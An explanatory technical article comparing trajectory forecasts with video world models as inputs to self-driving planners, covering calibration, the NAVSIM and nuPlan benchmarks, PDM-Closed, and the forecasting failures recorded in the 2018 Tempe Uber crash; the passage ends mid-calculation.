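# Predicting camera frames or predicting object trajectories: what each gives a self-driving planner

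## What a planner needs from a forecast, and the two kinds of forecast

A self-driving car has to commit to a path before it knows what the people around it will do. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h) it covers 45 metres in three seconds, and a path that is clear now may not be clear by then. Self-driving systems therefore forecast the next few seconds of traffic. Engineers call the self-driving car the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from other traffic. The planner is the software that chooses the car's path and speed.

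There are two main ways to forecast what happens next. One turns the scene into a list of labelled boxes, one for each car, cyclist or pedestrian, and predicts where each box will go. The other trains a generative model on driving video and uses it to generate the images the car's cameras would record next. The choice matters because a planner can only take a risk into account if the forecast represents it in a form the planner can use.

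### The planning loop

In a system built from separate modules, planning runs in a loop. Sensors measure the scene, and perception software turns the measurements into object positions and speeds. A forecaster predicts these several seconds ahead. The planner then generates candidate paths for the car and scores each for collision risk, progress and comfort. The car follows the start of the best path until new measurements arrive and the loop repeats, often ten times a second.

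Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, write the planner's task as an optimal control problem over a finite horizon of N steps:

minimise J₀(z₀, u₀) + … + J_{N−1}(z_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + J_N(z_N)

Here z is the state of the ego vehicle, u is the steering and acceleration, and each J is a cost term that penalizes, for instance, jerky motion or slow progress. The vehicle's physics, the traffic rules and the ban on collisions limit which z and u the planner may choose. The forecast defines the collision limit by predicting which places will be occupied at which times. It must give positions in metres and times in seconds, and it must be ready quickly. The learned forecasters that Bouzidi and colleagues tested took about 20 to 60 milliseconds each on a server-grade graphics processor.

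A planner that replans frequently can recover from many bad forecasts, since a better one may arrive a tenth of a second later, unless acting on the bad forecast has already used up the distance the car needs to stop.

### Trajectory forecasts

A tracked object is a road user represented as a labelled box with a position, size, heading and velocity, which the software follows over time. A trajectory forecast takes the object's recent history, that of its neighbours and the map, and returns K possible paths with a probability for each:

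(p₁, path₁), …, (p_K, path_K), where p₁ + … + p_K = 1

Each alternative, such as "crosses" or "waits", is a mode. Most current forecasters also put a bell-shaped spread around every predicted position, which makes the whole forecast a Gaussian mixture. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a standard test that *MotionLM* (2023) describes, a forecaster gets one second of history and predicts the next eight seconds as six weighted trajectories per object (K = 6).

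Forecasting each object separately does not give the probability that two objects will act in a particular way together. If a cyclist and a pedestrian each have a 0.3 probability of entering the lane, the probability that both do so could be anything from 0 to 0.3. A second task on the same dataset requires six weighted joint trajectories for two interacting road users, which provides the missing joint probabilities for that pair.

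### Video world models

A video world model generates future camera frames from past ones. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, define such a model by a conditional distribution, which for driving comes to:

p(future frames | past frames, ego action)

This distribution covers too many possible videos to list, so the model samples from it. Each sample, called a rollout, is one complete generated future, and a second rollout from the same starting frames may turn out differently.

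The "ego action" in the formula makes the prediction action-conditioned, meaning that it depends on what the ego vehicle is assumed to do. An ordinary trajectory forecast has no such term, so it assigns a pedestrian the same chance of crossing whether the car is about to brake or to speed up. But a pedestrian may well step out because the car has slowed. This difference between the two kinds of forecast is more a convention than a necessity, since some trajectory forecasters do take the ego plan as an input and some video models do not.

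Video also keeps details that a box with a velocity leaves out, such as a turned head or a ball rolling out between parked cars. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned driving systems, lists the loss of sensor information between modules among the main reasons for moving away from modular designs. However, a planner cannot compute a collision from pixels alone, so the system must first recover distances from the generated frames.

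*A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Wang and Yang, 2025) covers two common intermediate forms. An occupancy forecast is a grid that predicts which parts of space will be filled, without naming the objects that fill them. A latent future is a predicted internal feature vector of the coming scene, which the system uses directly and never decodes into an image or a list of objects.

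### A pedestrian at the roadside

In this example, an ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s in a lane 3.5 m wide. A pedestrian stands 45 m ahead, 3 m from the near edge of the lane. She either starts crossing now at 1.5 m/s, with probability 0.3, or waits.

If she crosses, she enters the lane after 2.0 s and leaves it after about 4.3 s. If the car keeps its speed, it reaches her after 3.0 s, when she is 1.5 m into the lane and in front of the bumper. Braking at 3 m/s² stops the car after 15²/(2 × 3) = 37.5 m, which is 7.5 m short of her. The car covers 7.5 m in half a second, so the planner can wait at most that long before braking at this rate. If it holds its speed until she steps into the lane, 15 m remain, and the car must brake at 7.5 m/s², two and a half times as hard.

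A trajectory forecast gives the planner two possible paths for the pedestrian, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The expected harm of keeping speed is 0.3 times the harm of hitting her, which far outweighs the few seconds and some comfort lost by braking. The same calculation would be just as easy with a probability of 0.01.

A common planner design that needs little computation skips this arithmetic. It takes the most likely mode for each object and ignores the rest, and here the most likely mode is that she waits. Bouzidi and colleagues compared a planner of that kind with a contingency planner, which prepares separate continuations for different modes but starts them all with the same first moments, so that the car can delay its decision until the pedestrian's intention is clearer. They ran both in 50 simulated scenes chosen for close interaction, with six learned forecasters. The single-mode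 planner had at-fault collisions in 10 to 16% of scenes and the contingency planner in 2 to 8%, at somewhat lower speeds. With only 50 scenes, 2% is a single crash, but the gap appeared with every forecaster. It appeared even when the researchers replaced the forecast with the recorded future (12% against 2%), so part of it must come from differences between the planners other than their use of the modes.

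A perfect video world model of the same scene would generate each future exactly as often as it would occur in reality. When the planner requests rollouts for "keep speed", each one shows her either stepping out or staying where she is. The model doesn't output the 0.3 probability that she steps out, so the planner has to estimate it by counting rollouts. With five rollouts, there is a 0.7⁵, or about 17%, chance that she waits in all of them and the planner gets no sign of danger. With sixteen, that chance falls to about 0.3%.

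Rare events require many more rollouts. If a pedestrian crosses with probability 0.01, the chance of seeing at least one crossing in n rollouts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 300 rollouts. A single crossing is still too few to estimate the risk with any precision. An action-conditioned model needs a new set of rollouts for every candidate path, so with ten candidates it must generate about 3,000 videos in the fraction of a second the planning loop allows.

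### Whether the odds are right

So far, the comparison has assumed that the stated 0.3 is correct and that the rollouts follow the true odds. Recent measurements are evidence against both assumptions.

The problem with stated probabilities starts in training. Each recorded scene has only one real future. The usual training method, winner-take-all, finds the predicted path nearest to that future, corrects only that path and raises only its probability. This stops all the paths from collapsing into one average, but *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that it also makes training work much like K-means clustering, which divides the space of outcomes whether or not the divisions are meaningful. One behaviour ends up split across many near-identical paths, each with a small share of the probability. This matters because forecasters commonly produce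 64 paths and pass on only five or six.

In the pedestrian's case, suppose the forecaster divides "waits" into five paths at 0.14 each and "crosses" into ten at 0.03. The totals are still 0.7 and 0.3, but a filter that keeps the five most probable paths keeps only those in which she waits. The five rollouts missed the crossing by chance, whereas this filter misses it every time. Wu and colleagues repair much of this without retraining, either by merging neighbouring paths and adding up their probabilities or by a single correction step that shares credit among similar paths. Better probabilities do seem to improve planning. In tests on recorded pedestrian scenes, *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found higher planning success where the forecaster's confidence was better calibrated, though routes and travel times were moderately longer.

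Video models have been tested more recently, and the results are worse. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven video models up to two seconds of real driving footage from each of 200 scenes and generated 16 continuations per scene and model. It used the same software to measure physical quantities, such as the gap to the vehicle ahead after four seconds, in the generated and real videos. The test does not require knowing the true odds for any scene. If the 16 samples and the real outcome come from the same distribution, each of the 17 values is equally likely to be the largest or the smallest, so the real one should fall outside the range of the samples in 2/17 of cases, or 11.8%. It fell outside in 28% of cases for Orbis 2, the best model by this measure, and 61% for the worst. In one scene, which the researchers picked to show the failure, the car ahead braked in the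 real video but in none of Orbis 2's 16 continuations.

More rollouts would not fix this. If a model generates crossings at a rate of 0.05 when the true rate is 0.3, a thousand rollouts only estimate the 0.05 more precisely. General-purpose video generators have a similar fault in simpler settings. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on scenes with known odds, such as a rolled die or a person walking up to a symmetrical T-junction, and found that they concentrated their samples on a few outcomes. Google's Veo 3.1 produced only one outcome for the die.

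In the driving test, Liu and colleagues gave the models past footage (and, for two models, past ego positions) but no planned action, so the models also had to predict how the ego vehicle would move. The largest systematic errors were in that prediction, so a planner that supplies the action should remove some of the error. Nine of the eleven models also did better than a forecast that ignores the scene and draws from the overall distribution of outcomes, so the samples do carry information. But they are too overconfident for a planner to estimate risk by counting outcomes. If a forecast states a probability explicitly, engineers can inspect it and adjust it afterwards, even when it is wrong. A video model's probabilities are spread through its weights, and measuring them took 35,200 generated videos.

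### Testing a plan against a recording or in a simulator

A forecast is useful to a planner if the car drives better with it. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to test this. Open-loop testing gives the planner a recorded scene and scores its plan against the recording, without moving the car to where the plan would have taken it. Closed-loop testing carries out the plan, usually in a simulator, and the planner makes its next decision from the resulting situation. Only closed-loop testing can therefore reveal whether a small steering error grows into a large one or the planner recovers.

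Open-loop tests are fast and use real sensor data. Their oldest measure, the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took, is a poor way to rank planners. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared this distance with closed-loop driving scores for seven systems and found no significant correlation.

NAVSIM, a planning benchmark built on recorded drives, takes a middle course. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced it, the planner receives camera images, lidar (laser range measurements), the car's own speed and acceleration, and a direction: left, straight or right. It plans once, four seconds ahead, and may not revise. A simple vehicle model then drives the plan at ten steps per second through a bird's-eye view of the scene, while all other traffic repeats its recorded motion and does not react. The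 result is the PDM score, or PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC ("no at-fault collision") is 0 if the car hits a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP is the car's progress along the route, as a share of what a rule-based reference planner could safely achieve. TTC is 0 if the car comes too close in time to a collision when projected forward at constant speed and heading. C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within comfort limits. Papers usually multiply the result by 100. The benchmark scores each scene separately and then averages the scores, so putting a planner's average subscores into the formula does not give its PDMS, as *S2Planner* (2026) warns.

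The pedestrian shows how the formula trades risk against progress. In four seconds the car covers 60 m at constant speed and 36 m under braking. Suppose that 60 m is the safe maximum when she waits, that stopping is the best anyone can do when she crosses, and that the braking stays within the comfort limits:

| Plan | Recording: she waits | Recording: she crosses | Average at 0.3 | Average at 0.01 |
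|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 100 | 0 | 70 | 99 |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | 83 | about 100 | about 88 | about 83 |

Braking comes out ahead once the chance of a crossing exceeds about one in seven. Below that, PDMS rewards the plan that drives on, even at a one-in-a-hundred risk of running someone over. (A real planner has choices in between, such as easing off the accelerator.)

The official test set also makes hazards far more common than they are on the street, because it excludes scenes in which a car that just holds its speed and heading scores above 80. This filter would remove the recording in which she waits but could keep the one in which she crosses. The test is therefore harder, but a good average score on it is weak evidence that a planner's probabilities match real ones.

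PDMS tracks closed-loop driving much better than distance from the human path does. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDMS and scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark whose simulated traffic reacts, though they compared only eight systems and the two rankings differed in places. One very cautious planner ranked third on PDMS but fifth on Bench2Drive, because Bench2Drive penalises driving too slowly. A later version, NAVSIM v2, lets other vehicles respond to the ego vehicle, though pedestrians still follow their recorded paths. It also adds a second round of planning from computer-rendered views near where the first plan ended. Cao and colleagues report that scores from this two-stage test explain about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores across 83 planners, compared with 70% for the best single-stage test.

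In the original NAVSIM, other road users do not react to the ego vehicle, which affects the comparison between the two kinds of forecast. A model that correctly predicts that another driver will yield when the ego vehicle edges forward gets no credit, because the recorded driver does not yield. It may even lose points for acting on that prediction, although a real driver would have yielded.

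## The nuPlan challenge: how object trajectories are forecast and how a planner uses them

Twenty-five teams entered the 2023 nuPlan challenge, a self-driving planner competition built on recordings of real traffic. The winning planner forecast other road users' trajectories by assuming each would keep its current speed and direction. Learned forecasters are far more elaborate, so the result raises the question of how much a planner gains from a better trajectory forecast.

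### How a learned forecaster works

Wayformer, a forecaster from the robotaxi company Waymo, is a useful example because several later systems build on it. Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2022), in *Wayformer*, give the network four kinds of input:

- the recent motion of the road user whose path it is to forecast (the target)
- the recent motion of up to 64 of the target's nearest neighbours
- up to 512 pieces of the surrounding road map, each a short line with a type
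- the states of up to 32 nearby traffic signals

The software shifts and rotates the scene so that the target sits at the origin, facing a fixed direction. This makes the network's input similar for left turns anywhere in the city. The network receives only the boxes from the perception software, the traffic signal states and a map made in advance, with no camera images.

The first half of the network, the encoder, combines these items by attention. For each item, it computes a weight for every other item, then updates the item with a weighted average of the others. Training adjusts the weights, so that the update for a car nearing a crossing can give a large weight to the pedestrian at the kerb and almost none to a van parked behind it. The computation grows quickly with the number of items. Eleven time steps of history can produce 1,579 items, or about 2.5 million pairs in every layer.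 Wayformer therefore uses 192 learned vectors to collect information from the items in the first layer, and later layers compare only those 192 with each other (about 37,000 pairs). Nayakanti and colleagues found that this kind of shortcut made their models 2 to 16 times faster with little or no loss of accuracy.

The second half, the decoder, starts from 64 more learned vectors, one for each mode. It again uses attention to update each vector with information from the encoded scene, then turns the result into a probability and a path for that mode, with a spread around each position. Finally, Wayformer merges the 64 paths into six by grouping those that end close together.

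Training compares the 64 paths with the one that the target really took. If k* is the predicted path nearest to the recorded one, the loss to minimise is:

loss = −log p(k*) − log N(recorded path | path k*, spread k*)

N is the bell-shaped density around the predicted positions. This formula expresses the winner-take-all rule. The first term concerns the winning path's probability, and the second concerns its position and spread. Wu and colleagues show that the second term makes each mode settle at the average of all the recorded paths for which it was the winner.

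The most common accuracy measure follows the same logic. The minimum average displacement error, or minADE, is the average distance in metres between the recorded path and the nearest of the K predicted ones:

minADE = min over k of (1/T) × Σₜ ‖predicted position k at time t − recorded position at time t‖

minADE measures whether the right future is on the forecaster's list and does not depend on the probability assigned to it. If the pedestrian from the earlier example crosses, a forecaster that gave her crossing a probability of 0.3 and one that gave it 0.0001 get the same minADE, provided both included the path. Benchmarks therefore add a second measure, mean average precision (mAP). It counts the nearest path as a hit if it is close enough and every other path as a false alarm, and it rewards forecasters whose hits have higher confidence than their false alarms. Soft mAP is a more lenient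 variant.

Waymo runs a yearly forecasting competition on its dataset, and the Motion Transformer (MTR) family of models won it three times in a row. *Transfer Learning Study of Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Predictions* (2024) explains that MTR clusters the recorded paths into a set of typical goal points and assigns one to each mode as a starting point. Every decoder layer then refines the path and looks up the map again around the path's new position. According to *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI* (2025), minADE fell from 0.605 m for the 2022 winner to 0.555 m for the 2024 winner, while mAP rose from 0.413 to 0.486. Wayformer had already reached a minADE of 0.545 m in 2022, which suggests that the later progress was mostly in ranking the paths.

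The more recent *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve the ranking of modes and to avoid the near-identical paths that winner-take-all training tends to produce. It generates the modes in order, each with access to the ones before it. Training credits the earliest mode that matches the recording and pushes later modes towards other futures. A faster version computes all modes at once, but each still draws only on the ones before it. It won Waymo's 2025 competition for forecasting interacting road users.

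The confidence scores in this design do not have to add up to 1. Zhou and colleagues justify this by arguing that a planner needs only the scores' relative ranking. That is true for a planner that considers only the most likely mode, but a planner that weighs risks needs the actual probabilities, because the pedestrian's crossing ranks second whether its probability is 0.3 or 0.01.

### Two plausible forecasts that cannot both come true

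Suppose cars A and B approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and only one can cross at a time. In half of all such encounters A goes first and B waits, and in the other half it is the reverse. A forecaster that treats each car separately gives each a 0.5 probability of going first. Both forecasts are correct. A planner that multiplies them gets this:

| Outcome | Product of separate forecasts | True probability |
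|---|---|---|
| A goes, B waits | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B goes, A waits | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Both go | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both wait | 0.25 | 0 |

Half of the probability goes to outcomes that never happen, so an ego vehicle following A might brake hard for an impossible head-on collision. A joint forecast avoids this because each of its modes describes a future for both cars, here "A first" or "B first".

Wayformer forecasts each road user separately, which Nayakanti and colleagues list among its limitations. Waymo's later model, *MotionLM*, forecasts road users jointly in half-second steps. At each step it picks one of 169 possible small movements for every road user, based on all the movements picked in earlier steps. If A has started onto the bridge, B's next movement depends on that. Choices within a single step are independent of each other. This is realistic enough, since a driver needs at least half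 a second to lift off the accelerator when the car ahead brakes.

The model repeats the process up to 512 times and groups the results into six joint modes. It estimates probabilities by counting samples, as a planner using a video world model would have to. But one sample for two road users over eight seconds consists of only 32 numbers, so generating hundreds of them is practical. When the researchers removed the interaction between road users, the overlap rate of predicted paths rose from 2.9% to 4.0%.

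Joint forecasting becomes harder as traffic grows. Ten road users with six modes each have about 60 million possible combinations.

A joint model can also make action-conditioned forecasts if engineers fix the ego vehicle's movements and let the model generate those of other road users. In one *MotionLM* example, the most likely forecast is that a pedestrian crosses when the model considers her alone, but that she waits when the forecast is conditioned on a car being about to turn across her path.

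Giving a forecasting model the ego vehicle's plan can make an unsafe plan look safe, as another example in the paper shows. The ego vehicle is stopped behind another car and considers moving forward. In recorded traffic, a driver in that position moves off because the car ahead has done so. A model that receives the whole ego plan at once can therefore infer from "the ego vehicle moves forward" that the car ahead will move too. The plan then looks safe, even though carrying it out would mean driving into the car ahead. *MotionLM* avoids this mistake by revealing the ego plan only up to the current time step. The version that received the whole plan would be more dangerous to plan with, yet it scored better on recorded data. Its soft mAP was 8.2% higher than without any ego plan, compared with 3.7% higher for the step-by-step version.

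### PDM-Closed: planning with constant velocity

nuPlan is a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. It gives planners a detailed map and the exact positions of all road users, so perception errors play no part. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds. In the non-reactive version other traffic repeats its recorded motion, while in the reactive version other vehicles adjust their speed to whatever is in front of them. The closed-loop score, from 0 to 100, combines collisions, road and direction violations, progress, speed limits and comfort. A separate open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches the human driver's over eight seconds.

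Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, started from a car-following rule more than twenty years old, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM):

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the desired gap. The constants a and δ set how quickly the car accelerates. On an empty road, the last term is close to zero and the car speeds up towards v₀. When the gap shrinks to s*, the last term reaches 1 and the car stops accelerating or brakes.

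Their planner, PDM-Closed, adds a forecast and a choice between alternatives. (PDM stands for Predictive Driver Model, and NAVSIM's PDM score takes its name from it.) It works as follows:

1. It searches the map for the lanes along the route and takes their centre line.
2. It forecasts every other road user for eight seconds by extending its current velocity in a straight line.
3. It generates 15 proposals by running IDM with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, at three positions: on the centre line and one metre to either side.
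4. It simulates each proposal for four seconds with the same kind of steering controller and vehicle model that nuPlan uses, to find out where the car would really go.
5. It scores the simulated proposals for traffic rules, progress and comfort, checks them for collisions with the forecast paths, and picks the best.
6. If even the best one leads to a collision within two seconds, it brakes as hard as it can.

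The whole process takes 91 milliseconds.

The earlier pedestrian example shows the drawback of assuming constant velocity. While she stands at the roadside, her velocity is zero, so the forecast keeps her there and the planner drives on. Once she starts walking at 1.5 m/s, the forecast puts her in front of the car, which is still about 45 m away and has room to stop. Frequent replanning makes up for the failure to forecast her intention. It would not do so if she stood half a metre from the lane and stepped out when the car was 20 m away. The car would then have to brake at 5.6 m/s² immediately, and a warning even half a second earlier would be valuable.

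Dauner and colleagues compared the planners on 1,118 scenarios:

| Planner | Type | Closed-loop, reactive | Closed-loop, non-reactive | Open-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | learned | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| IDM | rules | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | rules, with a learned addition | 92 | 93 | 84 |
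| Recorded human path | – | 80 | 94 | 100 |

The old car-following rule drove better than every learned planner, and PDM-Closed drove better still. The open-loop ranking was almost the reverse. Because the competition averaged the open-loop score with the two closed-loop scores, the team added a small network to PDM-Closed. The network adjusts only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, which nuPlan's controller does not use. The combined planner, PDM-Hybrid, therefore drives exactly like PDM-Closed, but its open-loop score is twice as high. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the challenge with an average score of 90, and the runner-up scored 87.

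The experiment does not test whether learned forecasts are useful to a planner. The learned planners in the table imitate the path a human driver would take and do not search through proposals using a learned forecast of other traffic. PDM-Closed also has a considerable advantage over them because it scores its proposals with a formula very similar to the benchmark's own.

Dauner and colleagues' experiments with parts of PDM-Closed removed are a better guide to the value of forecasting. The planner's reactive score fell from 92 to 86 without any forecast, to 88 without the choice of speeds, and to 89 without the sideways shifts. So even a crude forecast added six points. A perfect one could add at most eight more on this test, and probably fewer, since some of the remaining losses have other causes.

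The standard test also includes little traffic in which constant-velocity forecasts fail. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested the same planners in rarer situations, including jaywalkers, lane changes and parked cars blocking the lane. PDM-Closed scored 42, down from 92 on the standard test. It was still the best planner overall, but it did worse than plain IDM with jaywalkers. The study attributes this to PDM-Closed's short look-ahead, which it gives as two seconds, although Dauner and colleagues describe a four-second simulation. In one scenario, PDM-Closed avoided a collision by swerving around pedestrians at high speed. Dauner and colleagues also note that it never changes lanes and depends on precise maps and object positions that a real car may not have.

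### Why accurate forecasters did not drive better

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested this more directly by keeping the planner fixed and changing the forecaster. They ran eight forecasters, from constant velocity to neural networks that use maps and attention, in a simulator with dense, reactive traffic. They tested each forecaster with two planners, in 50 scenarios per planner. RVO takes a single forecast per step and picks a speed that avoids collisions, while DESPOT searches through many possible futures. They combined safety, speed and smoothness into one driving score. Because DESPOT hardly ever crashed, they counted coming within one metre of another road user as a collision.

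Forecasting accuracy on recorded data from the same simulator did not correlate significantly with driving performance. With the DESPOT planner, driving tended to be better when the forecaster was less accurate, but the trend was too weak to rely on.

Most of the mismatch arose because other road users react to the ego vehicle. For example, a driver may be waiting to merge in front of it. In the recording, the ego vehicle kept its speed and the driver waited, so a forecaster that predicts a merge is wrong. In live traffic, that same forecast makes the ego vehicle slow down, which opens a gap, and the driver merges. Tran and colleagues call this difference between recorded and live traffic the dynamics gap. When they measured the forecasters' errors during the simulated drives instead, accuracy and driving performance correlated strongly. They estimated that the dynamics gap explained 77%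 of the mismatch for RVO and 70% for DESPOT. Counting several modes instead of one also reduced the mismatch, but by less, especially with DESPOT.

Computing time accounted for much of the rest. The researchers ran DESPOT in real time and then slowed the simulation down, which gave it about 10 and 30 times as long to think. A selection of their results (higher is better):

| Forecaster | Time per forecast | Real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
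|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM (a small neural network) | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (attention and map) | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest recorded examples | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In real time, the planner performs better with fast forecasters because it can examine more futures before it has to act. When it has 30 times as long, its results with HiVT nearly match those with constant velocity but don't exceed them, so computing time cannot be the whole explanation.

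These results come from one simulator and eight forecasters, all from 2022 or earlier, and simulated drivers may be easier to predict than real ones. The effect of forecasting time also depends on the planner. RVO, which uses one forecast per step, drove the same at every setting. A planner that searches through many futures needs a forecast for each, so a delay of 24 milliseconds adds up.

### What a box leaves out

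All these forecasters receive road users as boxes. A pedestrian looking at her phone can have the same position, size and speed as one watching the approaching car. Nayakanti and colleagues note that Wayformer does not receive visual cues from pedestrians or the angle of a car's front wheels. Brake lights are another such cue, and they come on before a car has slowed measurably. Engineers can add cues one at a time, and the Waymo dataset does list the state of a vehicle's turn signals, but they have to think of each cue beforehand and build a detector for it.

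In *MoST*, Mu, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested a more general remedy at Waymo, adding camera and lidar data to the boxes and the map. Their software first divides the lidar points into detected road users, ten-metre squares of ground, and everything else, such as objects that fit no known category. A large image model, pretrained on general pictures, encodes how each piece looks, and a second network encodes its shape. Together they produce one vector per piece, a few hundred in all, which Wayformer receives alongside its usual inputs. Mu and colleagues give posture, gaze and road surface conditions as examples of what these vectors might convey.

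They report a 10.3% improvement in minADE and a 6.6% improvement in soft mAP. The two figures come from different versions of the model:

| Model | minADE (m) | Soft mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer, one decoder | 0.583 | 0.411 |
| with camera and lidar, 6 paths | 0.523 (10.3% better) | 0.421 (2.4% better) |
| with camera and lidar, 64 paths merged into 6 | 0.549 (5.9% better) | 0.438 (6.6% better) |
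| Wayformer, three decoders | 0.549 | 0.424 |
| with camera only, 64 paths merged into 6 | 0.539 (1.9% better) | 0.440 (3.7% better) |

The largest gain in distance is six centimetres, averaged over the forecast. The gains are smaller against the stronger version of Wayformer, which has three decoders, though that comparison used only camera data.

Little of this improvement seems to come from posture, gaze or brake lights. When the researchers added image features only to the detected road users, the gain was the smallest of any combination they tried. They suggest this is because a box is usually enough to predict motion, and because a scene contains only a few road users to attach features to. Lidar alone reduced minADE about as much as the camera did (0.549 m against 0.548 m), so shape accounts for much of the improvement that might seem to come from appearance.

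These are averages over all traffic, which is mostly cars following their lanes. The cases where a turned head matters are rare, but they can be the ones where someone gets hurt. On 4,024 scenes that Mu and colleagues selected because the forecasters did badly on them, soft mAP improved by 12.4%, about twice the overall gain, while minADE improved by only 3%. In one example, the model with sensor data predicts that a cyclist may suddenly cross the street, and Wayformer does not. The experiment did not isolate scenes where posture or gaze was the deciding cue, so it did not measure their value in those scenes.

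Others have since tried different additions. *LiMTR* (2024) gives MTR the lidar points on each road user, ten times a second, so that the forecaster can detect how a pedestrian's or cyclist's body moves. *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) attaches a language model that also accepts images to existing forecasters, and Waymo now uses a related kind of model in its cars. In *BEVTraj*, Kong, Kim and colleagues (2026) use camera and lidar features instead of a prepared map, which is expensive to maintain and goes out of date when a road changes. They report results competitive with other methods that don't use one.

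Sensor data may be most useful when the boxes are wrong. Mu and colleagues deleted half of the road users' boxes at random, and their model still reached a soft mAP of 0.416, slightly above Wayformer's score with every box. With 30% of the map missing, it scored 0.401, a little below Wayformer with the full map. A forecaster that relies on boxes alone has no sensor data to fall back on when perception loses an object or keeps changing its label, as happened before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

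## The 2018 Tempe crash: a forecast restarted each time the label changed

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, and none of them failed. The software tracked her until the impact but never forecast that she would cross the car's lane.

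The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published data from the software's log in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The log gives the label and predicted path for Herzberg at each stage, so readers can trace how the forecast went wrong.

### From detection to predicted path

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with lidar, radar and cameras. Its software processed each detected object in four steps:

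1. It tracked the object and calculated its speed and heading.
2. It labelled the object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", which meant unknown.
3. It assigned a goal typical of that label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally get the goal of driving along the lane.
4. It combined this goal with the object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history, to generate several possible paths.

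If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the planner changed the car's speed or steering.

When an object's label changed, however, the software stopped using its tracking history. It treated the object as new, with only one recorded position, which is not enough to calculate a speed. The software also gave no goal to objects labelled "other". It assumed they would stay where they were and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

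The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use their measured velocity to forecast that they would cross, but only while the label stayed "pedestrian". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not label anyone a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. One sentence in the NTSB report suggests the same, but the report's analysis says that the system could identify pedestrians and only failed to assign them the goal of crossing mid-block.

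### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was in the right-hand of two through lanes, travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s). Herzberg was crossing from its left.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the planner did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | nothing |
| 5.2 | other | stays still | nothing |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still | nothing |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | nothing |
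| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two paths above | nothing |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still | nothing |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left | nothing |
| 1.5 | other | stays still, partly in the car's lane | planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | found that steering no longer worked; withheld braking for one second |
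| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

(The car did slow a little before the impact, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.)

Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software predicted either that Herzberg would stay still or that she would travel along the next lane. Neither forecast included sideways movement, although she was walking across the road the whole time.

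A much simpler forecast, the constant-velocity rule that won the nuPlan challenge, would have put her in front of the car, provided it could use her positions at both 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact. At 5.6 seconds she was about 3 m from the median. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 6 m from the median, judging by the lane widths in the report. She was walking at roughly 1.8 m/s, and another 3.9 seconds at that speed would put her about 13 m from the median, inside the car's lane, which ran from about 10 to 14 m.

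### What a correct forecast would have allowed

At 3.9 seconds the car was 74 m from the point of impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², at which a car travelling at 20 m/s stops in 20²/(2 × 7) ≈ 29 m. It also limited jerk, the rate at which braking can build up, to 5 m/s³. Reaching full braking therefore took 7/5 = 1.4 s, which lengthens the stop:

- distance while braking builds up: 20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³/6 ≈ 26 m
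- speed at that point: 20 − 5 × 1.4²/2 ≈ 15 m/s
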